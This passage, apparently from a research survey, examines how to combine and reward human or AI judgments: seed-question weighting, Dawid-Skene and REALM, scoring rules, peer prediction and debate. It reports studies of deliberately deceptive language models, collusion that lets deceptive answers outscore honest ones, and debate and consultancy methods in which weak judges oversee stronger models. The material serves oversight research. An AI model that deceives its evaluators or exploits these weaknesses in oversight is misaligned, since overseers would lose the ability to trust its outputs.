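| Number of seeds | Rejected, independent seeds | Rejected, moderate dependence | Rejected, strong dependence | Rejected after correction, strong dependence |
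|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9% | 5.6% | 14.3% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 4.3% | 8.1% | 24.8% | 10.3% |
| 30 | 5.2% | 12.8% | 39.1% | 10.8% |
| 50 | 5.9% | 18.7% | 57.1% | 12.9% |
| 100 | 6.1% | 29.0% | 68.4% | 8.9% |

The 68% figure is an extreme case. The 45 published studies that Calleo examined used 7 to 21 seeds, and at those sizes the simulated rejection rates ranged from about 3% to 25%. But adding seeds of the same kind makes the problem worse. With 100 strongly dependent seeds, the test counts the expert's record as 100 pieces of evidence when it amounts to only about 13.

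Calleo's simplest correction divides T by a design effect, the factor by which dependence inflates T on average. This is equivalent to using a smaller effective number of seeds. In a study of oil markets and economic growth, the best expert had a T of 11.23 on 20 seeds, for a calibration score of 0.011. Calleo estimated a design effect of 1.83, so the 20 seeds count as about 11. The correction reduces T to about 6.1 and raises the score to about 0.11. The corrected figures in the table come from a more elaborate version, which simulates how T would vary for a calibrated expert given the estimated dependence.

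Estimating the dependence is difficult because all the experts face the same true answers. If most answers turn out higher than the experts expected, an unexpected common factor may have raised them, or the experts may share a bias toward low estimates. Calleo's method excludes this overall shift when it estimates dependence, so that a shared bias still counts against the experts. Telling the two explanations apart requires outside information, such as how the same quantities moved together in earlier years.

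A fairer score did not produce better forecasts in Calleo's simulations. Without a cut-off, on new questions under strong dependence, the original weights had an average error score of 0.834 in one panel and the corrected weights had 0.858. Lower is better, and a plain average would score 1. The original score penalized all experts too much, but it penalized those who really were miscalibrated the most. With the cut-off, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and the error scores rose to 0.960 and 0.977 respectively.

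Dependence between seeds also weakens the evidence that Cooke's weights beat equal ones. If an analyst splits related seeds at random, the same surprise affects both the seeds that set the weights and the seeds that test them. An expert who happened to expect a severe winter will do well on both. Calleo recommends keeping related seeds in the same set, but Colson and Cooke did not do this in their test.

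### Inferring reliability without known answers

Machine-learning researchers often have no questions with known answers, so they use methods such as Dawid-Skene (1979), which Kohli tried on language models. Dawid-Skene starts with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority vote. It uses these answers to estimate how often each rater gives each label when a particular answer is correct. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

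Suppose five pharmacists choose between two doses on each of 100 questions. Four of them learned from the same outdated reference book, which is wrong on 30 questions, and the fifth is right on all 100. The majority vote matches the book every time, so the method estimates that the four are 100% reliable and the fifth 70%. Recalculating the answers with these estimates changes nothing. The method ends with 30 wrong answers and ranks the most accurate pharmacist last.

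REALM, a newer method, estimates reliability while training a language model on the labels. As Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) explain in *REALM*, each rater has an expertise value β between 0 and 1. If a question has K possible labels, the probability that the rater chooses a particular one is

β × (the model's probability for that label) + (1 − β)/K.

A rater with expertise β = 1 follows the model's predictions, and one with β = 0 guesses at random. Training adjusts the model and the expertise values together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The method needs only one label per question, as long as each label is linked to the rater who supplied it.

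REALM works well when unreliable raters make scattered mistakes. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested it on crowdworkers' judgments of whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, using labels from the 150 workers who agreed most with the known answers and the 150 who agreed least. With all the labels available, a model trained with REALM was right 93.5% of the time, compared with 91.6% using Dawid-Skene and 84.9% using majority votes. Training on the correct answers gave 96.3%.

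In a simulation on a science test with four options per question, one rater was right 90% of the time and two were right only 10% of the time. REALM reached 56.6% accuracy, while Dawid-Skene reached 19.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The two bad raters chose their wrong options at random, so their errors had no consistent pattern for the model to learn.

A shared misconception does have a consistent pattern. If REALM's model learns the outdated doses in the pharmacist example, it perfectly predicts the labels of the four pharmacists who used the book. The best-fitting expertise for the fifth is 0.4, which gives a 70% chance of agreeing with the model. The training loss, which is higher when the observed labels are less probable, is about 0.61 per question. If the model learns the correct doses instead, it perfectly predicts the fifth pharmacist's labels, but the loss is 0.61 for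 each of the other four, or 2.44 in total. Training therefore favors the outdated doses.

The model might still avoid the mistake if it knew the right doses before training. Ghiasvand and colleagues' results on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, suggest this can happen. Each question has two options, so raters who are wrong all give the same wrong answer. With one rater who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time, REALM scored 65.7%, close to the 67.7% from training on correct answers. But when the expertise values adjusted too slowly during training, it scored 40.9%, worse than guessing. With nine bad raters, it scored 43.6% even with the faster adjustment.

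The paper attributes these difficulties to having only two options, which makes it hard to tell reliable raters from unreliable ones. Preference data usually has only two options as well, output A and output B.

### Questions beyond the seeds

Seeds can reveal a shared misconception that checking for agreement would miss, but only if some of them test it. If the developer's seeds included some of the 30 questions that the reference book gets wrong, the four pharmacists would do badly on them and the fifth would gain weight. If all the seeds came from the other 70, all five would have perfect records and equal weights, so the four would outvote the fifth on those 30 questions.

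The second case is more likely when a model knows more than its raters. Seeds need known answers, so they are mostly questions that people can already check, while the developer most needs the raters' help with questions that people can't. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, acknowledge a version of this problem in risk analysis, where analysts turn to experts when other data do not exist, so the experts' accuracy is hard to measure. The tests of Cooke's weights therefore show that an expert's performance on some seeds predicts performance on other seeds, but not that it predicts performance on the questions that prompted the study.

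The same is true when the experts are language models. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, weighted seven models by the probabilities they had given to correct answers on seed questions. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering many subjects, the weighted average was right 87.8% of the time, a plain average 83.8%, and the best single model 88.0%. The seed questions were a random 20% of those in each subject, so they were about as hard as the questions that followed.

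Suppose a doctor approves 95% of correct answers about doses, whether the questions are seeds or harder ones. She approves 20% of wrong answers to the seed questions, but 70% of wrong answers to the harder ones, where the errors are less obvious. Her approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, on the seed questions, but only by about 1.4 on the harder ones. An analyst who started with even odds and relied on her seed record would put the chance that an approved answer to a harder question was correct at 83%, when it was 58%.

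Training can also make a model's wrong answers more convincing, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment, so seeds should include errors from the model that raters are currently judging, not just errors from an earlier model or errors people wrote as test items.

The best evidence for transfer would come from questions that nobody could answer when the raters judged them but that someone settled later. Pharmacists could predict which of two doses will work better in a clinical trial before the results come out. Mathematicians could judge whether a model's proof is correct before a proof checker or a long expert review settles it. Researchers could predict whether an experiment will replicate. Williams and colleagues cite similar advice to favor seed questions that are predictions over those about the past, and questions from the experts' own field over those from related fields.

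The developer could also test the weights directly by setting them with seed questions that people can check at the time, then seeing whether they outperform equal weights on questions settled later. It would help if the seed questions varied in difficulty. If a rater's accuracy falls steadily as the questions get harder, the developer has a reason to expect worse performance beyond the hardest seed question, but if accuracy stays level, the developer has some reason for confidence in the rater there.

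Answers settled later are still an imperfect guide to a rater's skill. They may arrive after the developer has replaced the model, and a rater's judgment about one drug trial is weak evidence of whether they can judge a physics proof. The questions researchers can settle are probably easier than the ones they can't. Related questions may also depend on the same unexpected discovery, so they would not be independent seeds. For a question that nobody will ever settle, a developer has to rely on an argument that it requires the same skill as the seeds.

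Seed questions with known answers are easier to find for preferences, because surveys can check raters' estimates of what a community thinks. It is therefore reasonable to give more weight to raters whose estimates are accurate, but not to weight members of a representative sample who are only reporting their own reactions. If the developer weighted the members of a patient panel by their scores on medical questions, the panel would no longer represent patients equally.

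## Rewarding honest reports with scoring rules and peer prediction

Besides weighting raters' reports, a developer can influence what raters report through how it pays them. Paying the same for every label gives raters no financial reason to read the outputs closely, and paying only for correct labels gives them no financial reason to admit doubt. Economists and statisticians have designed payment rules under which honest reports earn raters the most, sometimes even when nobody knows the correct answer.

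### Penalties that make honesty pay

Suppose a pharmacist believes there is a 70% chance that answer A gives the right dose of a medicine. The developer asks for this probability and will later look up the dose. Under a proper scoring rule, the pharmacist expects the best score from reporting 70%. Unlike Cooke's calibration score, two simple rules have this property.

The quadratic rule sets a penalty of (x − q)², where q is the reported probability and x is 1 if the dose turns out to be right and 0 if it turns out to be wrong. If the pharmacist believes that the probability is p, the expected penalty is

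p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The rater's report q affects only the (q − p)² term of the expected penalty. That term is zero when q equals the rater's belief p and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the lowest expected penalty. If p is 0.7, reporting 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21. Reporting 1 adds 0.3², or 0.09, for a total of 0.30.

Other reasonable-looking penalties reward exaggeration. If the penalty is the absolute difference between q and x, an honest report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42 and a report of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.30, so the pharmacist does better by claiming to be certain.

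The logarithmic rule sets a penalty of −ln(the probability reported for what happened). At p = 0.7, the expected penalty is about 0.61 for reporting 0.7 and 0.76 for reporting 0.9. It is infinite for reporting 1, because the pharmacist thinks there is some chance of being wrong. Either rule stays proper if the developer multiplies every penalty by the same positive number or subtracts the penalty from a fixed fee.

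### What honesty leaves out

An honest rater who knows nothing about drug doses should report 50%. The quadratic penalty is then 0.25 whichever answer is right, and the report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds no information. Another rater may have learned an outdated dose and honestly report 95% for the wrong answer. The penalty is then about 0.90, which the rater had no reason to expect and could not have avoided by being more honest.

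The developer can treat an honest report of 50% like a "cannot judge" answer. The developer can also assess raters' competence from their average penalty over many questions. Raters who report 95% and are right 95% of the time have an average penalty of about 0.05, compared with 0.25 for those who always report 50%.

Payments can also motivate a rater to learn more. Suppose the developer deducts $4 for each point of quadratic penalty. A rater who would otherwise report 0.5 can save $1 by looking up the dose, and will do so if the search takes less than a dollar's worth of time. If no source available to the rater has the answer, a higher payment won't increase what the rater knows.

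*Collective Revelation*, a paper on combining expert opinions, lists three aims: giving experts a reason to be truthful, adjusting for differences in how much they know, and working without ground truth. Proper scoring rules achieve the first, and their penalties can help with the second, but they don't achieve the third because they need a known outcome to score reports against.

We can score a rater's report about a drug dose against a reference book or the result of a drug trial. A survey could likewise check a rater's guess about what a community prefers. But if a rater reports only that they prefer answer A, no later event will show whether they meant it.

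### Scoring raters against one another

Peer prediction replaces the missing outcome with another rater's report. The simplest version, paying raters when they agree, fails when one report is much more common than the other. Someone who has a bad meal at a popular restaurant may still expect the next customer to like theirs, so paying for agreement would encourage them to hide their bad experience.

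*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) describes a scheme in which each rater reports only what they observed. The system uses that report to calculate the probability of each possible report from a second rater, then applies a proper scoring rule to compare those probabilities with what the second rater actually reports.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of poor ones. After a bad experience, a buyer should think that another buyer has a 54% chance of a good one, so under a payment for agreement it would pay to report "good". The logarithmic rule reverses this:

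- If the buyer reports "bad", the system predicts a 54% chance that the second buyer reports "good". This matches the buyer's own belief, and the expected score is −0.69.
- If the buyer reports "good", the system predicts 71%, which the buyer believes is too high. The expected score is −0.75.

Miller and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, so no rater gains by lying if the others are honest. They also show that multiplying all the scores by a large enough number makes it worthwhile for raters to examine the product properly. When information is normally distributed, logarithmic scores can achieve this with less variable payments than quadratic scores, but they put no limit on the worst possible payment.

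The basic scheme makes strong assumptions. Raters and the system must agree on how common good products are and how often each kind of product gives a good experience. Different experiences must lead to different predictions about the next rater, and experiences must be independent given the product's quality.

Honesty may also not be the only equilibrium. Suppose every buyer in the example reports "good" without trying the product. The system predicts a 71% chance of "good" each time, so each buyer scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, which is better than the −0.63 they would average if all of them were honest. A buyer who reported "bad" instead would score −0.62, so no buyer has a reason to start being honest. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium because the reports don't depend on what anyone observed.

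Raters who compare model outputs could end up doing something similar without conspiring. If most of them save time by picking the longer answer, their choices predict one another very well, and a rater who checks the facts may earn less.

Peer prediction can also give a rater who knows more than the others a reason to misreport. Suppose a pharmacist knows the right dose and also knows that the other raters use an outdated reference book. The system treats a report of the right dose as a sign that others will report it too, so the pharmacist can expect a better score by reporting the book's dose instead. This breaks the assumption that all raters hold the same beliefs about how reports come about, in a case where one rater could have corrected the rest.

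### When a minority knows better

In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. Predictions are scored for accuracy. Each answer is scored by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual to its predicted share of the votes, so an answer does well if it is more common than people expected. Whoever runs the method doesn't need to know people's shared beliefs in advance, although the theory assumes that they have them. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, describe it as a method for private matters such as opinions and tastes, which makes it a candidate for preference ratings.

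The same two questions can also help find the correct answer. Suppose 70 of 100 pharmacists say that the dose is 10 milligrams, and 30 have read a recent correction and say 5. The 70 have not heard of the correction and expect 90% of the group to say 10. The 30 know that the correction is new and expect 75% to say 10. On average, the group predicts that 85.5% will say 10, but only 70% do, so 5 is more popular than predicted.

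Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than respondents predicted. Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most respondents said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no, presumably because they knew the capital is Harrisburg, expected to be in the minority.

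Asking people how confident they are does not solve the problem. Prelec and colleagues show this with simple models of two questions, the Philadelphia question and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). In each model, people start with the same prior belief, receive one piece of evidence each and vote accordingly. They also know how the votes would split if the right answer were yes and if it were no. The last two rows of the table follow from these assumptions.

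| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of yes | 58% | 33% |
| Share voting yes if yes is right | 95% | 67% |
| Share voting yes if no is right | 67% | 17% |
| Yes voters' confidence in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| No voters' confidence in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Actual share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average predicted share voting yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

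The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels but different correct answers, so no method that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. The predictions differ between the questions and can be used to tell them apart.

In tests on 490 items, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21.3% less often than the majority answer. The items included state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks, and skin lesions that dermatologists classified as benign or malignant. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted close votes and the method had little chance to overturn the majority.

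The art results show why a majority can be less accurate than its individual members. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Professionals know that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts this shared knowledge once for each voter. The surprisingly popular rule effectively lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

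The rule could therefore recover the right answer when pharmacists rely on the same outdated reference book, which majority votes and methods based on agreement cannot do. But some pharmacists must know the right dose, and the predictions must reflect how unusual that knowledge is. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the method can do no better than the evidence people have. It cannot recover the right dose if only the model knows it.

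A misinformed minority's answer can also be surprisingly popular. Suppose 10 of 100 raters believe a false rumor about a drug but know that few others do, so they expect 95% of people to reject it. The other 90 have barely heard of the rumor and expect 97% to reject it. The average prediction is 96.8%, but only 90% reject the rumor. Because the rumor is more popular than predicted, the rule selects it. The theory rules out this case by assuming that people know how the votes would split under each answer, but a developer usually can't check that assumption for a new question.

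### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models instead of human raters. Two models, the source and the target, answer the same question. A third model, called the expert, estimates how probable the target's answer is, with and without reading the source's answer. The source's score is

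log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 10% before reading the source's answer and 40% after. The source scores ln(0.4/0.1), or about 1.39. If the probability instead falls to 5%, the source scores about −0.69. The participating models take turns as source and target. The expert doesn't need to identify the right answer, so it can be much weaker than the models it helps to evaluate.

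The second term in the formula also makes uninformative reports less attractive. If all buyers in the earlier example always reported "good" and the expert knew it, the expert would already predict "good" with certainty, and every source would score zero, compared with an average of about 0.015 for honest buyers. But if the expert still assumed that reports were honest, each source would score ln(0.71/0.65), or about 0.09. The protection therefore depends on the expert adapting to how participants report.

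The first of the paper's two theorems assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs and that experts receive a logarithmic score for the accuracy of their probabilities. Under these assumptions, honest answers and honest probabilities form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payoff.

The second theorem allows prior beliefs to differ, provided that participants and experts are independent draws from the same population. With probability 1 − δ, nobody can then gain more than ε by being dishonest while the others are honest, if there are at least

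(16(I + L)/ε) × log((I + L)/ε + |A|/δ)

participants and at least as many experts. I limits how much one answer can change the log-probability of another, L limits how far prior beliefs can differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers. For a question with four options, with I and L both at 1, ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the formula requires about 1,500 of each. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem does not guarantee its result.

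In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then collected answers from four copies of the original model, one of which they had told to deceive. An expert model with only 0.135 billion parameters scored these answers by peer prediction. They used direct preference optimization to train the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy without using any answers known to be correct. It worked better than having a model judge the answers directly, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters.

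A second set of experiments tested whether the scores could tell honest copies of a model from deceptive ones. The experts had between 0.135 and 7 billion parameters, and the participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap grew, and still worked when participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Direct judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size.

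The proposed explanation is that a strong expert can largely work out the answer alone, so the source's answer makes little difference to its prediction. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest source helps it more and a deceptive one does more damage. The trend also held when the deceptive participant was the reading model that Wen and colleagues trained with RLHF, which nobody had instructed to deceive.

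Results for individual pairs of models were less regular. An expert with 0.36 billion parameters scored the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model higher on 80% of questions. A 3-billion-parameter expert did so for a 7-billion-parameter model on only 44% of questions, while a 7-billion-parameter expert did so for much smaller participants on 81%.

Detecting deception is also easier than detecting mistakes. The table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with whether an answer was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

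| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that such correlations tend to be low when one of the variables can only be right or wrong. That does not explain the negative correlations, which mean that the two largest experts tended to give wrong answers higher scores. When Qiu and colleagues instead compared average scores with average accuracy across subjects, the correlation was about 0.80 for mathematics, but only 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

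They suggest choosing an expert by testing several models on questions with known answers. This is sensible, but, as with seed questions, a model that does well on the test questions may not do well on harder ones.

Collusion is another limit, because the theorems cover only one participant deviating at a time. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers mostly still scored higher. Models that share a mistaken belief could have the same effect without any intent to deceive, because their answers would help predict one another.

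It is also unclear how to transfer the method to human raters. The answers in these experiments were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, and people, unlike language models, can't calculate the probability of such a text. With people, a developer would probably have to score short reports, such as a choice between A and B, and could use a language model as the expert.

### Paying people to compare outputs

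Research on paying raters mostly focuses on whether they are careful, not whether they are honest or know the answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who judges a share η of items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. An expert can check some of the labels to estimate η, but careful people can disagree about which output is better, so one disagreement is weak evidence of carelessness. On three of four preference datasets, even the best possible test would need about 100 to 500 checked labels per rater. If a company could afford to check that many labels for every rater each week, it could afford to have the experts do the rating instead.

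They propose showing the rater some items twice. If careful judgments of the same item differ with probability δ/2, the two labels match with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

A rater who is careful on 80% of items, with δ at 0.1, should match 86% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who always guesses. This test needs no expert and allows for differences in taste, but a pharmacist who relies on an outdated book would pass easily, as would a rater who always picks the longer output.

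A second method is to hide test items with clear answers, called golden questions, among the ordinary ones and pay a bonus to raters who do well on them. Golden questions serve the same purpose as seed questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows why adding more of them helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest. If a rater's effort were fixed, lengthening the test would quickly make the result almost certain. But raters can respond to this predictability by reducing their effort until they only just expect to pass.

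Their theory implies that golden questions should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary items. To find such questions, they select the comparisons on which a reward model is most confident. In most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model agreed with human labels on more than 90% of the comparisons in its most confident tenth.

They then compared these golden questions with obvious attention checks, such as "Please select the first option", in an experiment with 90 people. Raters who got every golden question right were more accurate on the other items than those who missed at least one. The difference was smaller for attention checks, probably because even a careless rater can spot an instruction. This shows that golden questions are better at identifying good raters, but not that a bonus makes anyone more careful.

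This way of choosing test items is risky when raters know less than the model. If the reward model is confident because it learned a shared misconception, the bonus goes to raters who repeat the mistake, and the rater who knows the correct dose fails the test. The researchers also suggest having specialists check the selected questions, but this would help only if the specialists don't share the misconception.

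Bonuses can also undermine peer prediction. Most schemes make honesty the best way to raise a rater's average score, but a rater who gets a bonus for passing a threshold cares about the chance of passing it. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that this difference matters for the peer truth serum, a scheme that pays more for matching another rater on a rare label.

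Suppose 20% of outputs seem unsafe to a typical rater, and two honest raters both choose "unsafe" on 12% of outputs. A match on "unsafe" earns 1/0.2, or 5 points, and a match on "safe" earns 1/0.8, or 1.25. When paired with an honest rater, another honest rater averages 1.5 points per output, and someone who always says "unsafe" averages 1. But the honest rater earns 5 points on only 12% of outputs, while the rater who always says "unsafe" does so on 20%. If the developer pays a bonus for a 5-point score on one randomly chosen output, always saying "unsafe" is the better strategy.

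Zhang and colleagues look for schemes in which honesty gives a rater at least as high a chance of reaching every possible score threshold as dishonesty does. One option is a lottery in which a higher score gives a better chance of winning a single fixed prize. This works, but payment then depends heavily on luck. Their alternative for questions with two options fixes in advance how often a rater may give each label. If a rater says "unsafe" too often, the system randomly changes some of those labels before comparing them with another rater's, which removes the advantage of overusing one label. The full guarantee does not extend to questions with more than two options.

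### Raters who want to influence the model

These payment schemes assume that raters care about money or effort and have no stake in how the model behaves. But a member of a patient panel may exaggerate to pull the model toward their own preference. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem without payments.

They show that in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the outcome of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad for the group by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting. With k raters, any strategyproof method can in the worst case achieve only 1/k of the best possible total benefit. The proof uses a classic result about voting, which implies that such a method must either always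 follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' compromise estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty. Suppose five patients want a model to mention 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9 side effects of a treatment. The average is 4.6, but the last patient can raise it to 8.2 by asking for 27, while the median stays at 4. Under further assumptions about which combinations of features the model can produce, they prove that raters can gain little by misreporting, and that the method's results approach the best possible as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

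The median protects the panel against exaggeration but gives no extra weight to patients who feel strongly for good reason. If the patient who asked for nine side effects had nearly died from one that doctors rarely mention, the median would still be 4. No scoring rule can settle whether such a patient should count for more, which is part of deciding who has authority over the model.

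## Helping raters judge through critique and debate

A rater who does not know the right dose of a medicine may still be able to check an argument about it. Suppose a model recommends 20 milligrams, and a second model objects that the patient's kidneys work poorly and that the drug's label lists half the usual dose for such patients. The rater can check both claims by looking up the patient's test result and reading the label, even if they knew neither beforehand.

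This helps only if the rater checks the second model's claim by reading the label, and so would notice if the model had made it up. If the rater sides with the second model because it sounds knowledgeable, the rating is worth no more than that model's opinion.

Researchers have studied three ways of giving raters something to check. In critique, a model comments on an answer before the rater judges it. In debate, models argue for and against an answer, and the rater acts as judge. In consultancy, which is mostly used for comparison, one model argues for an answer unopposed. All three end with a judge's verdict, unlike peer prediction, which scores answers without anyone judging them.

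### Why an opponent might help

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which one said the most useful true things. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a hypothesis to test in each setting.

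One of their examples shows how a judge could settle a question far beyond their own ability. Suppose a model gives a false count of the prime numbers up to about a million, and the judge cannot count them. An opposing model asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the two counts add up to the false total, at least one of them must be false, and the opponent identifies a false one. The models then split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

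In complexity theory, a judge who only has time to check a proposed solution can settle questions in the class NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. PSPACE is thought to be much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since people are not algorithms and trained models do not argue perfectly.

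Early experiments created the knowledge gap by hiding information from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 60% of the time without help, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. For model judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%.

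Khan and colleagues also made the arguments more persuasive by generating several and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. This made a model judge more accurate when two debaters opposed each other, but less accurate when a single consultant argued unopposed. Having an opponent seems to be why persuasiveness helped in debate, at least where the judge could rely on genuine quotations.

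Debate's advantage was smaller when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models to judge stronger ones on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but on the tasks with no hidden information, it was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. Consultancy was also easy to beat because the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

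When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose its own answer, judges were as likely to accept a wrong choice as a right one, so their acceptance was no evidence that the answer was correct. When one debater chose its answer and another argued against it, judges accepted right choices slightly less often and wrong choices much less often.

The judge's ability can still matter in a debate. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports that on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people and models into false answers, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On another set of questions, neither the judge's ability nor the debater's made much difference.

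### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. Weaker models judged whether a stronger model's answers were correct on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. In consultancy, the stronger model defended its own answer. In debate, another copy of the stronger model also acted as critic, arguing for or against the answer depending on whether it judged the answer correct.

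Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct answers and wrong ones. If 75% of answers are correct, a judge that approves everything is 75% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only about 43%, because it never finds a wrong answer.

The last two columns of the table come from a review of the judges' written reasoning. They show how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem itself.

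| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points of macro-F1) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
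| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairings and made no detectable difference to the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points, so the exact figures depend on the judge's prompt. In the three pairings that gained, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. That is the more useful improvement for training, because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for giving it.

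Debate helped only where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was less than one point better, if at all. The judges in those pairings also checked less once they had a critic's opinion to read. They summarized the opinion as testimony, while the other judges tried to verify it.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were also either both present or both absent in each pairing, so the study cannot show how much each contributes. In the pairings where the critique helped, the judge's score after reading it was within three points of the critic's own, so a judge that copied the critic would have scored about the same. Checking matters more when the critic might mislead the judge, which these critics had no incentive to do.

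A single critique gave nearly all the benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds of argument, judges in the three successful pairings reached the same verdict as they had with the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant did not help as much as adding a critic. A developer could therefore get most of the gain by showing raters one independent critique of each answer. It should first test whether the critic outperforms its raters and whether the raters check the critic's claims.

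### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with 507 people. They answered questions on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants began with a false general belief about their subject, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Each person chose between two specific statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

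Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. Under consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 92 people and the consultancy group about 80.

The debate group started below 50% accuracy, so its accuracy would have risen even if debate had only made people doubt their beliefs and guess. With 92 people, a final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing or than the consultancy group's 48.8%. The result is good evidence that debate moves people away from false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it leads them to true ones.

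Carro and colleagues got more accurate verdicts by combining the judgments of people in small panels, giving more weight to those who were more confident. The panels' accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it, the highest of any procedure tested with people. If judges err equally often whichever side is right, the likelihood ratio of a verdict after debate is about 1.4 for one person and about 1.9 for a panel. Discussing the debate before giving a final answer did not make human groups more accurate (63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after).

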